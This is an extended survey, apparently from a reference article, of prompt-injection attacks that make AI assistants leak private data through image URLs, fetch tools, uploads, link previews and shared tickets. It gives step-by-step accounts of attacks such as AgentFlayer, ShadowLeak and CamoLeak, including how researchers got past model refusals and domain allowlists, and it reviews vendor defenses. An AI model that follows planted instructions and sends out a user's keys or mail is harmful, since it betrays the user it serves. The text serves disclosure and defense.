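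The planted text has no effect until the assistant reads it, usually because the user has asked an ordinary question. The user may not notice which services the assistant consults to answer. OpenAI introduced connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts in mid-August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails*, ChatGPT uses these connectors automatically once the user has enabled them, so a question about today's appointments is enough to make it fetch the calendar. Users can turn off automatic use and choose sources manually.

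### AgentFlayer

Zenity (2025), a security company, announced AgentFlayer at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 6 August 2025. The name covers attacks on several assistants, which Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented in one talk. The best-known one used a document to get API keys out of a ChatGPT user's Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how it works:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a document, in white text too small to see.
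2. The victim uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.
3. ChatGPT follows the hidden text and searches the victim's connected Google Drive for API keys.
4. It writes the keys into the address of an image and puts the image in its answer.
5. The victim's browser requests the image, which delivers the keys to whoever can read the request log.

The hidden text, about 300 words long according to TechSpot, was written to look like a message from the user. It told a story about a developer on a deadline who needed the keys from his own Drive. Zenity Labs included the story because ChatGPT tends not to handle sensitive information without a reason.

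The first attempt failed at step 5 because the researchers' test server didn't pass ChatGPT's check on image addresses. OpenAI already knew that images could leak data, so before displaying one, ChatGPT sent its address to a service called url_safe and loaded the image only if the address passed. The researchers then stored a picture in Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file hosting for cloud customers, and found that ChatGPT accepted addresses there. Azure customers can log every request for a stored file, including any parameters at the end of the address. The keys went into those parameters and appeared in the researchers' log. Anyone can rent storage on this Microsoft domain, so a check that accepts the domain also accepts addresses an attacker controls.

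The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* notes that the attack could transfer only small amounts of data, not whole documents. It could still leak an API key, which is short and may give access to an entire service.

OpenAI repaired the flaw before the talk and paid a bounty of $1,111. The speakers' notes, *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), list the status as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)". That status covers only the particular text they used and does not establish whether ChatGPT still accepted images from Azure. The Decoder reports that the underlying method remains technically possible.

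Zenity Labs demonstrated the theft on Google Drive and inferred that an attacker could do the same with any connected service, such as GitHub, SharePoint or OneDrive. The inference is reasonable because the image trick doesn't depend on where the keys came from. According to TechSpot, Andy Wen, who directs security for Google Workspace, also said the weakness was not specific to Google's platform.

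### Whether AgentFlayer is "zero-click"

Zenity calls the attack "0click", but in its step-by-step account the victim uploads the file and asks for a summary. The Decoder describes an easier attack, in which the attacker only has to share the document with the victim. It says the victim doesn't need to do anything, but in its example the victim asks ChatGPT to summarize a recent meeting. TechSpot calls AgentFlayer a "true" zero-click threat and says the keys leak the next time the victim uses ChatGPT. Zenity's press release describes a different entry point, an "email-triggered" injection, and *Pwn the Enterprise* says the attacker needs only the victim's email address.

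If the victim has to upload the file, the attacker must persuade them to do so, and a cautious person can refuse. Zenity Labs suggests that a malicious employee could improve the odds by planting instructions in every document they can access. If sharing the file is enough, the victim doesn't need to know it exists, but ChatGPT still has to come across it while answering a question. TechSpot's wording is therefore too strong, because answering a question about the weather doesn't require opening a file in Drive. Zenity's detailed write-up documents only the upload version.

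In *Pwn the Enterprise*, a "1click" attack requires the user to do something ill-advised, such as following a link, while a "0click" attack leaves the user no tangible means of protection. The labels are confusing partly because they depend on what the victim could have done better and have little to do with the number of clicks. The notes also describe an email or invitation that takes over Gemini when the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. Gemini then shows a phishing link, or gives the attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. The attacker's text reaches Gemini without any help from the victim, but the speakers class the attack as 1click because the user carries out the harmful act.

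By this definition, the sharing version of AgentFlayer is zero-click. The upload version is doubtful, because users can protect themselves by not uploading a stranger's file, although Zenity Labs is right that people upload such files every day. A second Zenity Labs post also uses "0click" for an attack in which the victim uploads a file and asks for a summary. That attack sent out ChatGPT's stored memories about the user, or earlier messages in the conversation, and did not need a connector.

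As with EchoLeak, every version works only after someone sends the assistant a request. A more informative distinction is whether the victim has to select the attacker's content. Uploading a poisoned file requires that, but asking for a summary of today's mail does not, and security training is unlikely to persuade people to stop asking for summaries.

### ShadowLeak and a request from OpenAI's servers

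On 18 September 2025 the security company Radware published an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. In *ShadowLeak*, the user has connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. The attacker sends an email that looks like routine business about a restructuring but contains instructions for the agent, which can be invisible to the human reader. Later the user asks Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent reads a genuine HR email containing the employee's name and home address. It also reads the attacker's email and follows its instructions, opening a web address on the attacker's server that includes the employee's details.

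The agent opens that address with its own browsing tool, so the request comes from OpenAI's cloud rather than the user's browser, and nothing appears on the user's screen.

Radware also describes the attempts that failed before its attack worked. Its first emails simply told the agent to send the data to an outside address, and the agent refused. Presenting the instruction as a legitimate request didn't help. The researchers then asked the agent which tools it had and studied the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. When the email named the browsing tool and blamed failures on connection trouble, the agent sometimes made the request, but often without the personal data. The attack worked when the researchers had the agent encode the data first, supposedly for security. According to Radware, this succeeded because the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking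 string.

The final version worked in 100% of repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the crude attempts, so testing only those would have made Deep Research look safe.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware demonstrated the attack on Gmail and reports no tests on other connectors. It expects the same pattern to work with others that could bring in an attacker's text, including Google Drive, Outlook, Teams, Notion and GitHub. This is likely, since the agent would use the same browsing tool to send the data.

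Radware also considers this the first purely server-side leak by an AI agent acting independently in the cloud, according to SecurityBrief UK. The researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a similar leak in 2023, when ChatGPT used add-ons called plugins. In his demonstration, described in Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, one plugin fetched a web page with planted instructions, another retrieved the user's latest emails from Gmail, and the first then sent the result out by opening a web address. That leak did not depend on the user's browser displaying anything either, so Radware's claim holds only if "agent" excludes a chatbot with plugins.

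### Client-side and server-side exits

In a client-side leak, the user's device sends the data, typically when the browser loads an image. AgentFlayer and EchoLeak both worked this way. In a server-side leak such as ShadowLeak, the vendor's servers send it.

An employer can monitor the devices and network in its offices, so it might notice a client-side leak, but it can't see a request that goes from OpenAI's cloud straight to the attacker. ShadowLeak also didn't need a trick like the Azure one to get past ChatGPT's address check. Radware observed no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open, so the attacker could choose any destination.

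Radware concludes that server-side leaks are more dangerous and harder to prevent, which seems right for the employer. The vendor is better able to stop them because every request involved passes through its own systems, where it can inspect or refuse requests for all customers at once. How hard these leaks are to stop therefore depends largely on what the vendor chooses to restrict.

Companies can strip invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, but Radware considers this much less effective than watching whether the agent's actions still match what the user asked for. (Radware sells a protection product for agents.)

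### Calendar invitations that reach the mailbox

On 12 September 2025, six days before Radware's publication, Eito Miyamura of the security company EdisonWatch posted a demonstration on X, just after OpenAI added full support for MCP tools to ChatGPT. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails*, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions, which the victim doesn't have to accept. When the victim asks ChatGPT to look at the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT reads the invitation, searches the victim's mailbox for sensitive information and emails it to the attacker.

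The malicious text arrives through one service, and the private data comes from another. A user who thinks of the calendar as harmless may not expect it to affect the mailbox. The data leaves in an ordinary email, so checking image addresses would not have stopped the leak.

The demonstration used a feature available only in ChatGPT's developer mode, and the user had to approve ChatGPT's actions by hand. Miyamura said that people soon tire of these decisions and will "click approve, approve, approve". That may well be true, but the demonstration did not measure it. Tom's Hardware connects the attack with OpenAI's ready-made Google connectors, which ChatGPT consults automatically. Automatic reading makes it easier for the invitation to reach ChatGPT, but it doesn't mean that ChatGPT can send an email without the user's approval.

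EdisonWatch did not report the finding to OpenAI because it regarded the weakness as a known one that affects all products of this kind. As a result, there is no repair date. Users can set Google Calendar to show only invitations from known senders or ones they have accepted, which Tom's Hardware calls the most effective fix. This keeps strangers out of the calendar, but it does not stop planted emails or invitations from a colleague's hijacked account.

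Nassi, Cohen and Yair had already attacked Gemini-powered assistants by sending instructions in an email or invitation and waiting for the user to ask about emails, events or files. They could then switch on appliances in the user's home, record the user through Zoom or locate the user. SecurityWeek also reports that they could steal emails. The researchers told Google, which deployed dedicated mitigations.

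### GeminiJack and the company search index

On 8 December 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistant tools for companies, and Vertex AI Search, Google's platform for building search systems. Both used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. An administrator chooses which sources the system may search, and the system then searches them for every employee's question.

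Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the attack. The attacker hides instructions in the text of a shared Google document, an invitation or an email. When an employee later runs a routine search that brings up the text, Gemini searches the company's mail, calendars and documents for terms the attacker has chosen. It then puts the results in the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loads the image, it sends the results to the attacker's server.

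The attacker has to guess what employees will search for, which is not difficult. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes an example from Noma in which the attacker's document is about budgets. It comes up when any employee asks to see the company's budgets, and the employee still receives them. A single document can affect several people, whereas a poisoned upload affects only the person who uploads it. The attacker could have Gemini look for words such as "confidential" or "salary" without knowing anything about the company's files.

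According to Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, Noma wrote that the attack set off no traditional security tools. The leak was client-side, so a company could in principle have seen the request leave the employee's browser, but it looked like any other image load.

Noma reported the flaw to Google in June 2025 according to Infosecurity Magazine, and in May according to SecurityWeek. Google confirmed receipt in August, and the two companies had resolved the issue by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their search indexes, and separated the two products entirely.

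It is hard to judge how much Google's fix repaired. Noma's post says that it addresses the core problem, which is that Gemini confuses instructions with content. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know what had changed. Noma could have checked that its own attack no longer worked, but not whether Gemini now distinguishes instructions from content in general. Google has also limited how data can leave Gemini products. While testing some of them, the security company Tenable noticed that Gemini no longer displayed external images the way it once did.

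Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the GeminiJack flaw accurately, so the evidence doesn't rest on Noma's claim alone. Noma's video showed data leaving one Gemini Enterprise environment. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, writes that the flaw affected millions of users, but that is at most an estimate of how many people could have been exposed.

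### Attacks on hosted assistants in 2026

In January 2026, the security company Miggo described another attack that uses calendar invitations. Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026) explains that the invitation contains instructions that stay dormant until the user asks Gemini about the day's meetings. Gemini then creates a new calendar event and copies the details of all the user's meetings into its description, including participants and notes. If the attacker can see the new event, they can read those details. The GitHub demonstration leaked data in much the same way, through a pull request. To prevent the calendar leak, Google would have to restrict what Gemini may write into events that others can read.

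AgentForger, which Zenity reported to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, let an attacker create a new agent in ChatGPT with one click by the victim. The agent had the victim's identity and access to company services, and its instructions came from the attacker. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, the agent was persistent. Unlike a poisoned document or email, the attack did not depend on the user asking a question that led the assistant to retrieve malicious text. OpenAI resolved the issue within four days by removing a parameter from the web address involved. The fix could be that quick because the flaw was in a particular product feature, and closing it did not require the model to recognize malicious text.

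Check Point's attack through the shared software store inside OpenAI's systems, made public in September 2026, gave the victim almost no chance to notice it. Allan (2026), in *Sikkerhedshul i ChatGPT*, reports that the only visible sign was a small label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the messages. Someone who often asks ChatGPT about email could easily overlook the label.

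OpenAI offers an optional setting called Lockdown Mode for people with highly sensitive data. It restricts connections to external services and limits or disables live browsing, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads, which removes many of the ways ChatGPT could send data out from OpenAI's servers. Check Point found that data could still leave from the client side. ChatGPT can preview web pages it has coded, and it runs each preview in a sandbox that asks the user before contacting anything outside. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that the researchers placed another frame inside the preview and opened pop-up windows from it, and the sandbox's rules did not apply to those windows. The attack could start from a malicious prompt, a customized version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. OpenAI patched the flaw on its servers,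 so users did not have to update anything.

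## Leaks through web addresses and the failure of trusted-domain lists

EchoLeak, AgentFlayer, ShadowLeak and GeminiJack all ended with a request to a web address that contained the stolen data. The usual defense is an allowlist, a list of domains that the assistant or the user's browser may contact. EchoLeak and AgentFlayer got past such a list. Researchers have since found several other ways to do so, and some work even when the software enforces the list correctly.

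### What a request gives away

A web address contains a host name, which determines the server that receives the request, and a path, which identifies a page on that server. It may also contain a query, which holds extra values after a question mark. The server normally logs the path and query, so either can carry stolen data, even if the page doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an email address or document title in the query, which leaks even if the assistant's answer never mentions it.

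An address written by a model leaks data only when another program requests it. In a client-side leak, that program is the user's browser, and in a server-side leak, it is a tool in the vendor's cloud. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram also request any link that appears in a message so they can show a preview with a title and picture. The security company PromptArmor notes that without previews, the user would typically have to click the link before any data leaked.

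Page previews can also deliver an attacker's instructions to an AI assistant. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the titles, metadata and snippets that software collects automatically when it previews a page. Their test agent then sent out private data from its context in about 89% of 480 runs, even when its visible answer looked harmless. The agent used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in commercial assistants, so the rate may not apply to them.

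### A trusted host where anyone can open an account

Claude can run code in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited network access. In 2025 the default setting, "Package managers only", let the code contact a short list of hosts, mostly ones that programmers download software from. The first entry was Anthropic's own API, the interface other programs use to access Claude.

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, realized that an attacker can have an account with Anthropic too. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the attack he published in October 2025:

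1. The user asks Claude to summarize a document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. Claude looks up the user's last conversation and saves it to a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs code that uploads the file to Anthropic's API, using the attacker's key instead of the user's.
4. The attacker finds the file in his own Anthropic account.

The sandbox allowed the upload because the host was on its list. One upload could contain up to 30 MB, far more than fits in a web address. The data also travelled in the request body, so a check for private data in the address would have found nothing.

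The attack required network access, which SecurityWeek reports was on by default only on certain plans. It also required Claude to follow the attacker's instructions. Rehberger's first attempt worked, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because a readable API key in the instructions looked suspicious. He got past the refusals by mixing in a lot of harmless code.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic's bug-reporting program closed the ticket within an hour, calling it a model safety issue and out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic said such leaks were in scope and closing the ticket had been a mistake. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate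 only with the logged-in user's account. This would block this leak with little inconvenience to users, but he suspects that other hosts on the trusted-domain list have similar weaknesses. GitHub, for example, is on the list and lets anyone open an account.

In January 2026, PromptArmor used the same exit to take files from Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that Anthropic had released two days earlier. The company described the flaw as acknowledged but not remediated. Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, used it again in March as part of an attack that the security company Oasis Security calls "Claudy Day". (Some press reports, such as TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, spell it "Cloudy Day".)

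The Claudy Day attack works without connectors or MCP servers. The victim follows a link that opens Claude with a question already typed into the input box. The link also contains instructions that the box doesn't display, and Claude receives them when the victim presses Enter. Claude then searches the victim's past conversations for a sensitive topic and uploads what it finds to the attacker's account. The hidden instructions appear in the conversation after the victim sends the question, but by then the upload may already be under way.

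Luz also describes routes that failed. Claude refused to fetch suspicious-looking addresses, and its fetch tool wasn't available in the first exchange. Sending the data to the API as an ordinary prompt failed because Anthropic doesn't let account holders read back the prompts sent with their keys. Uploading the data as a file worked because the attacker could ask Claude to read the file out, even though they couldn't download it directly.

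Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instruction flaw by the time Oasis Security published. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary last updated on 27 May, says Anthropic was still addressing the other flaws. Oasis reused the upload method in a later report on Claude Desktop and said Claude could still reach the API from its sandbox.

### A redirect on a trusted domain

An open redirect is a page that forwards visitors to any address named in the link. Anthropic's claude.com domain had one, and the Claudy Day attack used it to bring in victims. Google Ads requires the host name shown in an ad to match the host name of its link. An attacker could therefore buy a search ad that displayed claude.com and passed this check, but sent anyone who clicked it to the prepared link with the hidden instructions.

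In Claudy Day, the attacker used the redirect only to bring in the victim, and the data left through the file upload. But an open redirect on an allowlisted domain can also leak data. The model requests an address on the trusted domain that contains the attacker's address and the stolen data, and the redirect forwards the request to the attacker. OpenAI gives this as one reason why lists of trusted sites are not enough, since a check of only the first domain misses where the link ends up.

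The host can prevent this by checking every address in the chain before following it. That doesn't help if the trusted server makes the second request itself, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak, because the second address never reaches the browser.

### A trusted domain that lapsed

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for AI agents that work with those records. Companies can put Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form on their websites to save what a visitor enters as a record of a potential customer, or lead. In an attack called ForcedLeak, Noma Security submitted instructions through such a form. Willison's *ForcedLeak* reproduces the planted text, which looked like a list of questions, including one about mixing colors. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the new lead, the agent collected the email addresses of the company's leads and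 wrote them into the web address of an image.

Salesforce's content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other content, should have blocked the attacker's image. But one of the listed domains had expired, and Noma's researchers registered it for $5, according to BeyondMachines. The browser then loaded the image from a server they controlled. Salesforce Ben quotes Noma as saying that data exfiltration "would have been impossible" without this bypass.

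The browser enforced the policy correctly, and only the domain's owner had changed. Domain registrations expire unless they are renewed, so any domain on an allowlist can eventually pass to a stranger if nobody tracks its registration.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The disclosure followed on 25 September. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce also recovered the expired domain. According to The Hacker News (2025), the new list stops the agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. However, it needs the same upkeep as the old list.

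### How much a choice of address can carry

Suppose that the vendor stops the model from writing anything into an address, so that it can only request addresses that already exist. The model still chooses which one to request, and the attacker can see the choice in the server's log. A choice among N addresses carries log₂ N bits. With 64 addresses, each request carries 6 bits, enough to identify one character from an alphabet of 64. A random 40-character key over that alphabet contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits, so the attacker can obtain it in 40 requests. With more addresses, fewer requests are needed:

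| Addresses available | Bits per request | Requests for a 240-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 240 |
| 16 | 4 | 60 |
| 64 | 6 | 40 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 20 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 12 |

To halve the number of requests, the attacker has to square the number of addresses. For a key, the number of addresses quickly becomes large, but many secrets are much smaller. For example, an attacker needs only two addresses and one request to learn whether a company is planning layoffs.

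These figures assume that the attacker sees the requests in order and that the model can request the same address more than once. If the requests may arrive out of order, the attacker can prepare a separate address for each possible character at each position, or 64 × 40 = 2,560 addresses for this key. The attacker could also use only 240 addresses, one for each bit of the key, if the model requests just those whose bit is 1. That would take about 120 requests on average, and neither their order nor any repetition would matter.

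### A trusted proxy

The CamoLeak attack used this kind of channel against GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a researcher put instructions in a hidden comment in a pull request. When someone asked Copilot about the pull request, the instructions entered its context, and Copilot could read any private repository that person could read.

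GitHub allowed browsers to load images only from GitHub's own domains. Images from elsewhere had to go through Camo, GitHub's image proxy, which fetches an image from its original server and passes it on. Camo accepts an address only if GitHub has cryptographically signed it. The model couldn't produce a valid signature, so it couldn't put stolen data into a new address that Camo would accept.

The researcher got GitHub to sign an address for each letter and symbol in advance, all leading to his own server, and included them in the hidden instructions. Copilot then wrote out the private text as a row of images, one per character. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing, while the researcher's server received the requests in order. He also had Copilot add a random number to each address, because a proxy may keep a copy of an image and not fetch it again, which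 would have hidden repeated letters.

In the demonstration, the researcher obtained the description of an unpatched vulnerability from an issue in a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for a cloud access key and send out the result. GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025 by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. The flaw was disclosed in October, and Legit Security rated its severity 9.6 out of 10.

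### Fixed addresses that spell out the data

OpenAI blocked ShadowLeak by restricting ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, according to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*. ChatGPT would not add anything to an address, even when instructed to.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around OpenAI's rule against ChatGPT changing web addresses by putting a list of ready-made addresses in an email. The list had one address for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, and one for a space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT read the email, found the private data, converted it to lowercase and opened the address for each character in order, without changing any of them.

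A choice among 37 addresses carries about 5.2 bits. That is enough for names and most plain text, but converting the text to lowercase would corrupt a case-sensitive key, so stealing one would require a longer list or a different encoding. Radware also made a version with numbered addresses, so that the order of the requests didn't matter. That version needs 36 addresses for each position, or 360 for a block of ten letters and digits.

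Radware could also make the leak permanent. OpenAI didn't let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat that had already used connectors, but ChatGPT could still use connectors after using memory. If the user uploaded a poisoned file once, it could make ChatGPT save a rule in memory to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message. The email had to contain the attacker's web addresses because ChatGPT would not open them from memory. In another variant, the email made ChatGPT send the attacker's server email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the server then sent the same email to those addresses.

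Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and three days later sent an improved version of the attack, which it says worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

A similar leak affected Claude in 2026. Willison (2026) reports that researchers obtained a user's name, home city and employer through Claude's web-fetching tool, which could follow links in the pages it had fetched. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the tool's ability to follow such links. This limits the addresses available to an attacker, but it also stops Claude from using the tool to click through from an index page to an article.

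### Link previews

An assistant can leak data even if it may contact only Slack and post in only one private channel. Slack fetches any link in a message to create a preview, which is called unfurling. If the link leads to an attacker's server and contains private data, the server receives the data without anybody clicking. A user might reasonably overlook this and let the assistant post without asking for approval, since no outsider can read the channel.

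Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* demonstrates this with the Slack MCP server that Anthropic published as an example when it introduced the protocol. In one scenario, a developer asks Claude Code to examine a source file that contains invisible instructions. Claude reads the passwords and keys in a local settings file and posts a link containing them to Slack. In another, a user asks Claude Desktop to summarize a document and post the summary for his team, and the message includes a link containing text from a different Slack channel. The user must either have approved posting in advance or approve the message without noticing the link.

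Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the server, although it isn't clear whether the report was the reason. Anthropic no longer maintains the server and won't release a patch, yet people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* is the official US record of the flaw. In *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling*, VulnCheck scores it 9.3 out of 10 and says it affects all default deployments. Rehberger scored it 7.5, which seems more accurate because the attacker also needs to get text into the context of an agent that can read something worth stealing.

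The fix is two settings that tell Slack not to preview links or media in the server's messages. Rehberger recommended them, and Willison (2024) passed on the advice in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do about* in August 2024, three months before Anthropic released the protocol. The only drawback is that colleagues see a bare link. Other combinations of agents and messaging apps remain exposed. In 2026, PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people often use through messaging apps, was vulnerable by default when used through Telegram.

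Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar flaw, according to Willison. It could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. When a message was displayed, requests for images in it could carry data to an attacker, even though the user was the only recipient.

### Turning off images

If an assistant's answers don't display images, the browser doesn't request any, so an attacker can't use a lapsed domain or a signed proxy address to leak data through them. Rehberger reported image leaks to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft restricted images in Bing Chat that May, while OpenAI showed little interest in a fix.

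Images could still leak data in 2026. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* lists SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw in which HTML in an answer could become active while the answer loaded, much as in GitLab Duo.

GitHub's users, like GitLab's before them, lost little when images were turned off, but people who ask an assistant for a chart, a product photo or a map lose more. Turning off images also doesn't stop leaks through fetch tools, previews or links that the user clicks. Before the CamoLeak researcher found a way to leak data through images, he had made Copilot write private code into a link that would leak the code if the user clicked it.

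### Allowing only addresses that are already public

In January 2026 OpenAI described a check based on the exact web address rather than the reputation of its domain. A separate crawler, with no access to conversations or accounts, records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. OpenAI reasons that an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

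This check would stop AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak, because the model in those attacks made up a new address for each victim. It would also stop ZombieAgent if the crawler had never found the 37 addresses. But an attacker can publish such addresses on an ordinary website and wait for the crawler to find them. According to daily.dev's summary of Rehberger's assessment, mapping letters to recorded addresses is still a possible bypass. The check makes the attack slower to prepare and easier to trace, but a choice among N recorded addresses still carries log₂ N bits.

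In a post on designing agents to resist injection, OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it is meant to detect when information from the conversation would go to a third party. The user then sees the information and can confirm or refuse. This works well for an address that contains a salary, but one that ends in a single letter looks harmless, and the user would have to notice the pattern across dozens of them.

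The check also applies only to web addresses, so it wouldn't help with data sent in the body of a request, as in the uploads to Anthropic's API. OpenAI says that the check doesn't make the content of a page trustworthy either.

The check interrupts users when they open links a crawler can't have recorded, such as a page that appeared a minute ago, a private sharing link or a search result made for one person. OpenAI objects to strict domain lists because frequent warnings train people to click through without thinking, and its own warnings could have the same effect on anyone who often opens such links.

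### Limits on repeated requests

A cap on requests would also slow down an attacker who spells out data one address at a time. If an assistant may make ten requests per task and the attacker has 64 addresses, at most 60 bits get out, or ten characters of the key. Getting the whole key out in ten requests would take 2²⁴ addresses, about 16.8 million. OpenAI's check would require every one of those addresses to be in the crawler's index, so the two measures are much stronger together than separately.

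A cap on page requests does little to protect short secrets, though, and an attacker can sometimes continue the leak in a later task. A cap also hurts the most useful products. Deep Research may open many pages to write one report, so a limit of ten would ruin it. A limit of several hundred would still allow the 40 requests needed to leak the key.

Rehberger suggests two refinements, according to daily.dev. The assistant could keep copies of pages it has fetched, and it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would hide repeated letters from an attacker who uses one address per letter. But an attacker could get around both with a longer list of numbered addresses like Radware's, which never repeat. CamoLeak's random numbers would no longer help the attacker, provided that the check compares the complete address.

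### Blocking live requests

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits live browsing and external connections, is the strictest of these defenses. With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The attacker's server has no requests to log, so no data can leak this way, however many addresses the attacker has prepared. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that they don't depend on a model recognizing an attack.

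OpenAI introduced the mode in February for companies, schools, healthcare providers and other organizations, and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Users lose Deep Research, Agent Mode and images in answers, and a stored copy of a page may be out of date. OpenAI says that most users don't need the mode. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the loss of functionality is worthwhile for people at elevated risk (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI Help*).

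Willison approves of the design because it stops data from leaving with rules that injected text can't override. He also points out that having such a mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. The mode doesn't keep injected instructions out, so a file containing them can still make an answer wrong.

It also has to cover every route by which a request can leave. Check Point used pop-up windows to get data out while the mode was on, and OpenAI has since patched the flaw. Administrators can also permit particular apps, and particular actions within them, because some companies can't work without them. If an administrator allows ChatGPT to post messages in a chat service that previews links, that service may make the request that ChatGPT no longer can.

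## Leaks through tickets, databases and messages that outsiders can read

Lockdown Mode and the earlier address checks restrict which web addresses an assistant or browser may contact. But an attacker doesn't need a web address if he can read something the assistant can write to. For example, a customer who files a support ticket can usually see the replies to it. If injected text makes an employee's assistant add private data to the ticket, the customer can log in and read it.

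A shared record is a ticket, database row, comment or message that both an outsider and the assistant can read and write. An attacker can put text in the record for the assistant to read, then collect the private data that the assistant writes there. In the GitHub demonstration, private data leaked this way through a public pull request.

A network allowlist doesn't block such a leak because every connection is permitted. The assistant sends the data to a service that its user connected on purpose, with the same kind of call it would use for a genuine reply. The attacker then fetches the data from his own computer, through the page that all the company's customers use. To distinguish the leak from a reply, a filter would have to identify which text is private and who can read the ticket, and it can't get that information from the web address.

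### A support ticket that exposed a private table

Supabase hosts databases for applications, and its MCP server lets coding agents query and change them. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a customer's ticket could leak a table of keys through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The example database belonged to a support desk, as Tansive, an open-source project that built a defense against the attack, describes. One table held the tickets, a second held the messages in them, and a third held API keys that no customer should ever see. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the account by General Analysis, in which the attack takes four steps:

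1. The attacker files a support ticket with instructions for the coding agent in its text.
2. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent queries the database, and the attacker's text enters its context.
3. The agent reads the table of keys.
4. It inserts the keys as a new message in the attacker's ticket.

Any customer could write to a ticket and read the answers. The developer started the query, but it ran under `service_role`, a database account exempt from row-level security (the rules that determine which rows each account may see).

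Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which "remain[s] fully enforced", but conceded that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. The two versions are compatible, because the database enforced its rules on the accounts they cover and the agent was using an account they don't cover. Supabase added that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. One of its engineers complained on the discussion site Hacker News that General Analysis had neither followed the company's disclosure process nor answered its messages.

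Supabase's main advice is now never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. It recommends using a test database or an anonymized copy, which contains nothing worth stealing. This suits people who write software, although Supabase admits that many who build applications with AI tools have only one database and work directly on it. Support staff have to work with real tickets, so the advice doesn't suit them.

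### Help desks that take tickets from strangers

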